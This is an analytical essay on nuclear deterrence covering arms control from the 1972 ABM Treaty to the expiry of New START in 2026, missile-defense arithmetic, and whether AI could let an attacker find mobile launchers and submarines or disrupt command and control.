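In 2023 Avey reviewed Lieber and Press's book together with the other three recent critiques of the nuclear revolution. He noted that the critics all concede that nuclear weapons have made major war between nuclear powers less likely. Yet their own arguments are reason to doubt even this, because states that compete as hard as they describe should sometimes end up fighting. Avey tried to explain why such states seldom do.

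Avey's main answer is the fear of inadvertent escalation, meaning nuclear use that senior leaders did not intend or that resulted from a mistake. Jervis had relied on the same fear, and Avey adds that it rises and falls. In peacetime, leaders are busy with other things and know little about the procedures that might draw them into a nuclear war. As a crisis grows, both sides ready their forces and the danger becomes obvious. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, John F. Kennedy discovered that an American spy plane had accidentally strayed into Soviet airspace. States can therefore compete intensely for years and still pull back when fighting is near.

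Avey uses this to explain Kargil. The fighting took place in remote mountains, the two governments could communicate, and India kept its nuclear weapons under tight control, so the risk of an accident was low enough for a war to break out. India then avoided widening it, partly because it worried about Pakistan's looser control of its own weapons. The explanation is plausible but hard to test with only one war.

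The idea fits the Russian and Chinese cases better than a simple claim that nuclear weapons produce peace. The United States and its allies acted most freely where their forces were unlikely to meet Russian or Chinese ones, as with sanctions and export controls. They were more careful over Ukraine, where they sent weapons but not soldiers. The two carriers the United States sent near Taiwan in 1996 are a partial exception, but China was then too weak at sea to do much about them.

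Avey also replies that the pressure to compete differs between states. The skeptics draw heavily on the case of the United States, which has promised to protect dozens of allies and has tried hard to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Britain and France have behaved much more as the theory of the nuclear revolution would predict. States that face an enemy with stronger conventional forces tend to need larger and more varied nuclear forces than other states. Avey thought China was still following a fairly restrained policy in 2023, although it was expanding its arsenal quickly.

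After 1991, Russia and China faced an opponent with stronger conventional forces, so by Avey's reasoning they were among the states under more pressure. His reply therefore helps explain British and French restraint more than Russian and Chinese restraint.

### Refutation or limit?

The losses do not refute the substitution argument, which is only that nuclear weapons protect a state's survival, not everything for which states once needed allies. No foreign army tried to conquer Russia or China or overthrow their governments, and in most of these cases nobody had reason to expect one to try.

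A defender of the argument could abuse this distinction by claiming after every loss that survival was not at stake. Defenders should therefore specify in advance what would count against the argument. It would be seriously weakened if a stronger state invaded a country with a secure second strike to remove its government, or used the threat of invasion to dictate that country's domestic policy. Ukraine's seizure of part of Kursk falls far short of either.

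But leaders do not always accept the distinction. In February 2022, Putin described Western policy toward Ukraine as a matter of life and death for Russia. If he meant it literally, he did not trust his nuclear weapons to keep Russia safe, and he should have badly wanted an alliance with China. But his deployments suggest that he did not fear a NATO invasion. By Finnish accounts, Russia moved most of its troops near the Finnish border to the war in Ukraine, even though Finland was joining NATO.

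A military coalition probably would not have saved much of what Russia and China lost, either. A Chinese promise to defend Russia would not have prevented the Orange Revolution, and Russia could not have supplied China with advanced chips. Taiwan is the main exception. If Russia had promised to fight beside China, the United States would have had to prepare for war in Europe and Asia at once, and might have sent fewer ships to the Taiwan Strait. The substitution argument cannot explain why China never obtained such a promise, because China's nuclear weapons did not protect its claim to Taiwan. A better explanation is that Russia had nothing to gain in Taiwan that was worth a war with the United States.

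## Arms control and mutual survivability, 1972 to 2026

For decades, treaties helped keep the American and Soviet (later Russian) second strikes secure. A missile that survives a first strike is useless if the attacker can shoot it down, so the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses. START I and START II, signed in 1991 and 1993, aimed to cut the multiple-warhead missiles best suited to a first strike, and inspectors checked the numbers. The last treaty limiting these arsenals expired in February 2026. Russian leaders complained for most of this century that American missile defenses threatened their deterrent, so their response shows how a nuclear power acts when it thinks its ability to retaliate is at risk.

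### Why defenses matter most after a first strike

At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on missile defenses. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, found the idea absurd because he believed defensive weapons saved lives. McNamara thought each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. The Soviet leadership came to accept limits within a few years.

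The ABM Treaty banned missile defense of a whole country. It let each side protect two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a field of missile silos in North Dakota but closed the site in 1976, months after it opened. Interceptors around silos protect the ability to retaliate, because they help missiles survive a first strike. The treaty was mainly meant to prevent a large defense of cities, which would reduce the damage that retaliation could do.

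The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for hitting long-range warheads in space. If it fires four at each incoming warhead, it can engage 11. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, which is close to the system's test record, and the shots are independent. Four interceptors then have a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of stopping a warhead.

| Warheads arriving | Warheads engaged | Expected number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
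|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 11 | 11 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 20 | 11 | 9.7 | 0 |
| 500 | 11 | 490 | 0 |

The 44 interceptors might well stop two warheads but would hardly dent a salvo of 500. A first strike can turn a large salvo into a small one. In 2000 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. If it had fired all 20 at a defense like today's, nine would have met no interceptor at all. If an American attack had first destroyed each missile with a 91 percent chance, as in the earlier example, 1.8 would have survived on average. The chance of at least one warhead arriving would have been 85 percent without the defense, but with it only

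1 − (1 − 0.09 × 0.0625)²⁰ = 0.107

or about 11 percent. In the inequality R × D > G, that brings R down almost to the 0.1 at which the attacker in the invented example broke even.

These numbers overstate how well the defense would work, because a real warhead may travel with decoys, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool all four. Still, the numbers explain why Chinese and Russian officials objected to a system that could never have stopped a full attack. They also show that the ABM Treaty protected China more than Russia, even though China never signed it, because Russia would have had hundreds of surviving warheads and could have ignored 44 interceptors.

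### Multiple warheads and the purpose of counting

A missile with many warheads is a good weapon for a first strike, and if it is in a silo, it is also a tempting target for one. If two rivals each have 100 silo missiles with ten warheads apiece, the side that shoots first can aim two warheads at every enemy silo using 20 missiles and have 80 left. If each missile carries only one warhead, the same attack takes 200 missiles, and the attacker has only 100. Neither side can then disarm the other, so neither has much reason to rush to strike in a crisis.

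START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and halved the Soviet force of heavy ten-warhead missiles, from 308 to 154. START II would have gone further by eliminating all intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) with multiple warheads, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) recounts. Submarine missiles could still carry several warheads, because an attacker can't aim at a submarine it hasn't found. Many Russian politicians thought this unfair, since Russia had most of its warheads on land and the United States had most of its at sea.

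Inspections let each side check that the other kept to the limits. Under New START, the treaty that later replaced START I, each side declared how many warheads its missiles carried and gave every missile a unique number. Inspectors arrived at short notice and picked a missile. Its crew then opened the nose, and the inspectors counted the objects inside, which stayed covered to hide their design. According to Outlook India, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. A government that knows roughly how many warheads its rival can launch can work out how much of its own force would survive them. Without that knowledge, planners tend to assume the worst and build more.

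Counting missiles can also make them less likely to survive an attack. The treaties therefore let inspectors count mobile missiles at their bases without following them when they left. China had more to lose from any inspection because it relied on concealment.

### The end of the ABM Treaty and START II

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He argued that it belonged to the Cold War and prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states" such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force because the Russian parliament had made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty.

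Vladimir Putin had called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but no threat to Russia. Abandoning START II gave him a cheap way to keep it from becoming one, because Russia could now keep its heavy Soviet missiles and put several warheads on new ones. If a single ten-warhead missile survived an attack, the United States would need 40 of its 44 interceptors to stop it, at four per warhead. This made Russian retaliation harder to stop, but the heavy missiles stayed in silos and were no more likely to survive an attack. The United States later reduced its own land-based missiles to one warhead each, although no treaty required it.

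The two presidents had signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, in May 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range forces, but the limit took effect only on the last day of 2012, when the treaty was due to expire. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, so inspections stopped for more than a year when START I ended in December 2009.

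New START restored them in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A separate limit of 800 included launchers not in use. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the warhead limit was about 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's and 74 percent below START I's. The actual number of weapons could be higher because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

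New START put no meaningful limit on missile defenses. In its preamble, the two countries acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons were related, and Russia declared that it might withdraw if American defenses grew enough to threaten its forces. The United States replied that its defenses were not aimed at Russia. Both positions were reasonable, since the interceptors of the time did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but no treaty now prevented the United States from building many more.

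### The weapons of March 2018

On March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Putin devoted much of his annual address to new weapons. He presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and complained that nobody had listened to Russia's warnings. The table shows the weapons' progress.

| Weapon | How it would get past defenses | Record |
|---|---|---|
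| Avangard, a glider on top of a large missile | Maneuvers through the upper atmosphere, below the reach of interceptors that work in space | On duty in small numbers since December 2019 |
| Sarmat, a heavy silo missile | Carries many warheads and decoys, and can approach over the South Pole | Flew in April 2022; a missile apparently exploded in its test silo in September 2024; Putin said in 2025 that it would enter service in 2026 |
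| Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine | Flies low and can take long detours | Russia reported a flight of 14,000 kilometers in October 2025 |
| Poseidon, an underwater drone with a nuclear engine | Avoids missile defenses altogether | Putin announced a test under nuclear power in October 2025 |
| Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from aircraft | Flies fast and maneuvers | In use against Ukraine since March 2022, with conventional warheads |

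Development has been slow and sometimes dangerous. An explosion at a naval test site in August 2019, which American officials linked to Burevestnik, killed at least five Russian specialists. Lieutenant General Gebara (2026) of the U.S. Air Force told Congress in April that Russia was still working on both nuclear-powered weapons as part of its modernization. He also warned of anti-satellite nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia would break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty by deploying them, and they could blind or destroy a missile defense that depended on satellites.

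Russia didn't need these weapons to get past 44 interceptors. Putin may have been preparing for a much larger American defense, which would have been prudent given how long such weapons take to develop. He may also have wanted to impress voters and gain something to trade in negotiations. Work on gliders like Avangard also began before the decision that supposedly prompted it. Soviet engineers started in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based defense.

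The new weapons also add less to a second-strike capability than they may appear to. Avangard and Sarmat stand in silos at known positions, so an attacker would try to destroy them on the ground. Poseidon would be hard to find at sea, and missile defenses could not stop it. It might take days to cross an ocean, but retaliation doesn't have to be quick. Poseidon is therefore probably the best fit of the five for a state that worries about both a first strike and a missile shield.

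Russia accepted that New START covered some of its new weapons. In November 2019 it showed Avangard to American inspectors, and the missiles that carried it counted toward the treaty's limits. Burevestnik and Poseidon fell outside the treaty because it defined strategic weapons as ballistic missiles and bombers.

### How the remaining limits ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Soviet leaders had feared that American missiles in West Germany could reach their command posts in about ten minutes, too quickly for anyone to order retaliation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the treaty, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019. American officials also pointed out that China, which was never a party,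 had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

New START lasted longer, but its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On February 21, 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, his terms for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France. Russia stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. In March, Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023) reported that Moscow would also stop giving notice of missile tests. But a day later, Russian officials said they would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

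Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits, and apparently it mostly did. The State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. But the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the department also had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield for the whole United States, which he later named Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had said they relied on deterrence against Russia and China and built defenses only against smaller arsenals. Trump's order also covered attacks by "peer" adversaries and called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles soon after launch. In May he said the shield would cost about $175 billion and be ready by the end of his term in January 2029.

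Outside estimates were much less optimistic. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so the United States would need hundreds of them to keep a few close enough to a launch site to be useful. A country that fired many missiles at once from one area could overwhelm those few. A country left with only two or three missiles after a first strike could not, so even a defense that could stop only a few missiles could worry an opponent who feared being attacked first.

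In his order, Trump also promised to guarantee the American second strike, and some of the planned defenses might do that by protecting bases and command posts. But the Federation of American Scientists considers a layered shield based in space "fundamentally incompatible" with accepting mutual vulnerability. That is true of the plan's aim, but Russia and China have to decide what to build years before anyone knows whether engineers can achieve it.

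Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, as NTI reports, that "if it expires, it expires". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes last-minute talks in Abu Dhabi about a six-month informal understanding. The United States had not replied to Putin when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The two countries then had no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

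### The American case against the treaties

Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating, in a post reproduced by the news digest Briefly. Thomas DiNanno, his undersecretary of state for arms control, argued more carefully that the treaty ignored some of Russia's new weapons and all of its shorter-range nuclear weapons, which Gebara puts at about 2,000. According to Liang, DiNanno said Russia's advantage in shorter-range weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Last Cold War Treaty* also quotes him as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", because the United States now faced several.

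The complaint about violations is partly fair. Russia broke the treaty when it refused inspections and stopped sending data, and a limit is less useful when nobody can check it. But the State Department's own findings do not support a charge that Russia grossly exceeded the numerical limits. The shorter-range weapons do give Russia an advantage, but mainly over American allies in Europe. Most of these weapons cannot reach the United States from Russian territory, so they have little effect on whether American forces would survive a first strike.

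China's buildup is the strongest part of the American case for more warheads. The United States negotiated the limit of 1,550 warheads when China had a few dozen missiles that could reach America, and China has since built hundreds of silos. American planners would need more warheads than they did in 2010 to be able to attack both Russian and Chinese missiles, but probably not to retaliate against both countries, because 1,550 is already far more than retaliation requires. The case for more warheads therefore depends largely on wanting counterforce weapons, which the Russian and Chinese governments regard as a danger to their own second strikes.

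Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, drew the opposite lesson from China's nuclear build-up. Two days before the treaty expired, she told senators that an informal limit with Russia would still serve American interests. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes her warning that facing China's build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time would harm American security. Uploading means adding stored warheads to existing missiles. Her argument is persuasive for the next few years, since Russia and the United States can upload much faster than China can build new warheads.

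### Since February 2026

Russia and the United States disagree about whether any limit remains. According to Associated Press (2026), Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, and that he had "reason to believe" Washington was in no hurry to abandon them. Six days later, the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said that he knew of no such agreement, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Both statements can be true, because each government can stay below the limits without an agreement. But Putin's offer covered only one year, to February 2027, and included no inspections.

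Both sides could expand quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates what each could add to its deployed forces:

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads, over several years | About 400 warheads |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 warheads, over many months | 200 to 300 warheads |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, within days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons |

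Adding weapons to bombers would do little for a surprise attack, because bombers take hours to reach their targets. An extra 450 submarine warheads would let the United States aim two at each of 225 more silos. Putting three warheads on a land-based missile instead of one would make its silo a more valuable target, which was the problem START II was supposed to solve. Some American land-based missiles would also first need new hardware to carry and release several warheads, according to TWZ, a military news site.

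In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said his forces were ready to add warheads if ordered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). Congress has also provided $62 million to start reopening submarine launch tubes that the Navy closed to comply with New START. Outsiders would struggle to detect added warheads, because the work happens out of sight and the United States and Russia no longer exchange data.

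Talks have made little progress. In June 2026, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed American signals about a possible discussion, but that no dialogue was under way and Washington would first have to change its policy toward Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Ryabkov*, 2026). In October, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous, and the Kremlin still wanted future talks to take account of British and French weapons (Soha, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026, a Vietnamese news report). President Emmanuel Macron had announced in March that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which will make French weapons harder to take into account.

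On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has one paragraph on nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits, dates or inspections. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in Associated Press' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

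Ryabkov was even less encouraging the day after the summit, telling reporters that there was no basis for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China too (Kommersant's *Ryabkov*, 2026). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the discussion but that the three countries had not yet scheduled any consultations on nuclear risks (Life.ru's *Ushakov*).

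China has the least reason to accept limits. It says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, and it broke off arms control talks with Washington in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with a three-way agreement to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with each of the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The paper also cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled every silo. China could therefore accept that limit without giving anything up, but the limit would not slow its build-up.

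### New weapons instead of allies

Each time Russia saw a threat to its ability to retaliate, it responded mainly by changing its own forces. In 2002 it kept its multiple-warhead missiles, and in 2018 it revealed weapons meant to evade defenses. It protested alongside China but neither sought nor offered a mutual defense treaty.

This fits the substitution argument. A missile defense lowers R by stopping warheads that have already survived, and a state can raise R again with more warheads, better decoys or a different route to the target. An ally can do little to help with any of these. In 2002, Russia had thousands of strategic warheads, and China could have added only about 20 vulnerable missiles to a joint threat against the United States. Russia gained more by keeping one heavy missile than it would have from a Chinese promise of support.

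This is a mild test, however, because the 44 interceptors never came close to stopping a Russian second strike. Russia's leaders could therefore respond slowly and at moderate cost. Their behavior shows how a nuclear power responds to a distant threat to its deterrent. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within a few years, and could not build a replacement in time, might behave differently.

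China, with its much smaller force, lost more when the ABM Treaty ended, but it did not seek a coalition either. It waited a long time to expand its arsenal, which suggests that its leaders were not badly frightened in 2002 or were too far behind to do much in response.

The treaties also complicate the nuclear explanation for the 1990s, when theorists expected a coalition against the United States. The ABM Treaty and START I were both in force, so the security of Russia's second strike depended partly on American consent. An American government that accepted limits on its own defenses also looked less threatening than one that refused them. This evidence therefore fits the benign-intent explanation as well as the nuclear one.

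Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 is further evidence that its leaders trusted their arsenal. Putin gave up inspections and data on American forces to protest American support for Ukraine. A leader who feared a disarming attack would have wanted to know how many warheads the United States had ready to fire, and would hardly have given up that information in protest.

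## How AI could threaten a second strike

Russia had decades to prepare for American missile defenses, but a state whose rival gained a large lead in artificial intelligence (AI) might have much less time. AI systems can already sort satellite pictures, pick faint sounds out of noise and find flaws in software, and an attacker could use these capabilities against a nuclear arsenal.

Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever enable a disarming strike against a major power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that it probably could not, in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

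### What accuracy had already done to silos

Part of this debate predates the recent advances in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. With two warheads aimed at each silo, and assuming each warhead's success is independent of the other's, the chance of destroying the silo rises from 17 percent in 1985 to 99 percent in 2017.

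Better accuracy also makes it more useful to aim a second warhead at the same target. In older plans, the first warhead's explosion could destroy or deflect the second. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 88* (2017), Lieber and Press think this problem disappears once warheads stop missing, because the second is then needed only if the first fails in flight.

AI adds little to an attack on silos, because their missiles survive mainly by being launched before the attack arrives or because there are too many silos to hit. Finding mobile weapons is the harder task for an attacker.

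### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and radio intercepts than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign engineers pictures they can use to train image-recognition software.

AI would mainly speed up the search for mobile missile launchers. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour can be anywhere in a circle whose area grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it.

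| Time to analyze the picture | Flight time of the weapon | Distance the truck could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 km | 2,200 km² |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 km | 310 km² |
| None | 10 minutes | 7 km | 140 km² |

Cutting the analysis from 30 minutes to 5 shrinks the area about sevenfold, so an attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. But software cannot remove the limit shown in the last row, because the truck keeps moving while the weapon is in the air.

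In a RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe a model that includes this delay. If warheads took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three of the larger American submarine warheads, or five of the smaller ones, to cover a single launcher. Two hundred launchers would take 600 to 1,000 warheads, not counting any aimed at silos. One or two accurate cruise missiles per launcher would be enough if fired from nearby, but the attacker would first have to move them there, and even then each chance to strike would last only minutes.

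The attacker would also have to track mobile launchers continuously. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses an argument for real-time tracking that assumes a satellite passes over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones help fill the gaps. A truck can drive 16 kilometers in that time, which may be enough to reach a tunnel. Lieber and Press based their own analysis of satellite coverage on North Korea's roads, and Ludvik points to a footnote in which they admit that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) studied a proposed American radar system. He thought that Chinese launchers might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but that fairly simple countermeasures could stop the radar from tracking them continuously.

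Many of these countermeasures need no advanced technology. Crews can drive at night or under cloud, hang netting over roads and build decoy trucks. If a state has 200 real launchers and 800 decoys, an AI system that classifies each vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time would identify 190 of the launchers and mistake 40 decoys for launchers, leaving the attacker with 230 targets instead of 1,000. But it would also misclassify ten real launchers as decoys. The attacker could destroy more of these by also shooting at doubtful vehicles, but this would take more warheads.

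Geist and Lohn report that experts at a 2017 RAND workshop were divided over whether AI could track and target an enemy's launchers. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could, but a group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed because people can fool most systems that learn from data. Geist has since argued that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

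AI will probably make mobile launchers less safe, especially for a state with few of them and little practice at hiding them. It is much less likely to let an attacker find every launcher in a country the size of China at once.

### Detecting submarines

Navies search for submarines mainly by listening, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that, as Winter-Levy mentions, they sometimes collide with one another.

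AI could combine signals that are too weak to be useful separately, such as sonar recordings, the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the faint wake a submarine may leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines large groups of radar satellites looking for wakes, with underwater drones following whatever the satellites find. He says satellites with lasers could also detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 meters in clear weather.

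The loss of light in seawater limits the laser proposal. If very clear seawater removes 4 percent of the light in each meter, then after traveling 200 meters down and 200 meters back, less than one ten-millionth of the light remains (0.96 to the power of 400). AI can help interpret a faint reflection, but it cannot recover light the water has removed, and submarines can stay deeper to avoid detection by lasers.

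In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (August 2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced sonar processing offers a real, though incremental, improvement. Stefanick stresses in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that a navy can use the same sensors and drones to protect its own submarines. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their governments can most easily do this. A navy can also jam an enemy's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

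*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (Australian National University, 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the advantages of missile submarines are likely to disappear within about 30 years. Part of the disagreement is about dates, since Sanchez is writing about the near term. His more recent, technology-by-technology study is better evidence for the next decade, but it is less informative about a world in which AI makes physics and engineering advance much faster.

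A submarine's vulnerability also depends heavily on which country operates it. Cote (2019) writes that undersea geography is to some degree "destiny". Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and according to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times trailed every one deployed. Lieber and Press have to rely on such Cold War cases because current capabilities are secret. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable.

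This difference would favor the United States in a contest with China. American submarines have direct access to two oceans, while China's have to pass a chain of islands to reach the open Pacific and may still be noisy. China is working on underwater drones and a surveillance program called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China cannot yet challenge American power under the sea.

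### Improving missile defense

A missile defense has less than half an hour to detect a launch, predict the missile's path and hit the warhead. AI could speed up each step, but it would help most by telling warheads from decoys. Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys. If the defense cannot tell them apart and fires four interceptors at each object, it uses 40 of the 44 interceptors the United States now has. If AI picked out the warhead, the defense would need only four.

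However, AI may have no way to tell decoys from warheads. In space, no air slows a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a designer can put the warhead inside a balloon too. The software also has to learn from data about enemy decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have strong reason to hide this data and could stage misleading missile tests.

Someone would still have to build the interceptors. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them in orbit, an idea the United States dropped after the Cold War because of its cost. He thinks Golden Dome is a step in that direction. Rivals would see the system being built and have years to add warheads and decoys. They could also bypass it with a weapon like Russia's Poseidon or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

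### How high the bar is

Suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker destroys or misses each one independently. The survival formula used earlier for silos then gives these results:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | practically 100% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.9995 | 0.1 | 10% |

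Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 0.90 to 0.99 would be a major advance and would greatly limit the damage if war came. But there would still be an 87 percent chance that at least one launcher survived. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker could miss no more than about one launcher in 2,000.

An attacker would also have to destroy submarines and silos, not only launchers. Even with a 90 percent chance of destroying all the targets in each of the three groups, its chance of complete success would be 73 percent. It could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, so its leaders would have to trust estimates from models. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system to locate all of China's weapons. Winter-Levy adds that the United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. As with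 China's silos in 2000, these reasons for restraint are weaker in a crisis.

### Disrupting nuclear command and control

The calculation for 200 launchers assumes that each one survives or fails by itself. But all of them may depend on the same command system. If a cyberattack had a 90 percent chance of keeping launch orders from every launcher, the chance of retaliation would fall from 87 percent to

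0.10 × 0.87 = 0.087

or about 9 percent. That is just below the 10 percent at which the attacker broke even in the earlier invented example. Doubling the number of launchers would hardly help, because the chance of retaliation could never rise above 10 percent.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale points to Anthropic's AI model Mythos, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system outright but might confuse it, slow it down or make its operators doubt what they see. Even a delay could help an attacker still searching for launchers and submarines.

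AI that finds flaws for attackers can also help defenders repair them, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that AI could improve cybersecurity as well as undermine it. An attacker would have to enter some of the best-protected networks in the world and stay undetected. Testing malware on the real system would risk discovery, and the other side might interpret an intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack.

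Governments also avoid relying on one network. According to Lalwani, the American command system consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. If a state has ten ways to send an order, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of blocking each has only a 35 percent chance of blocking them all. This protection disappears if the ten channels share a flaw, so it helps to use different software and frequencies, isolate some networks from the others, and keep some equipment that is not digital.

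Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which its commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Geist and Lohn write that the Soviet Union reportedly considered launching its surviving missiles automatically, but chose a system that would pass the decision to officers in the field. China is probably more exposed than Britain or Russia, because its crews need orders to fit the stored warheads to the missiles.

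An attack can also fail because the same error is repeated across many targets. If the attacker relies on one AI system to find every launcher, a type of decoy that fools the system once may fool it every time. An attacker that did not know this would greatly overestimate its chances of success.

### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to respond to each new threat. Pimpale agrees that they would try but thinks they might not be able to afford it. In his view, a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and AI could lower the cost by automating most of the work of designing and producing weapons.

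He explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, missile defense is too expensive to sustain. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the rival runs out of money first.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example's $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut.

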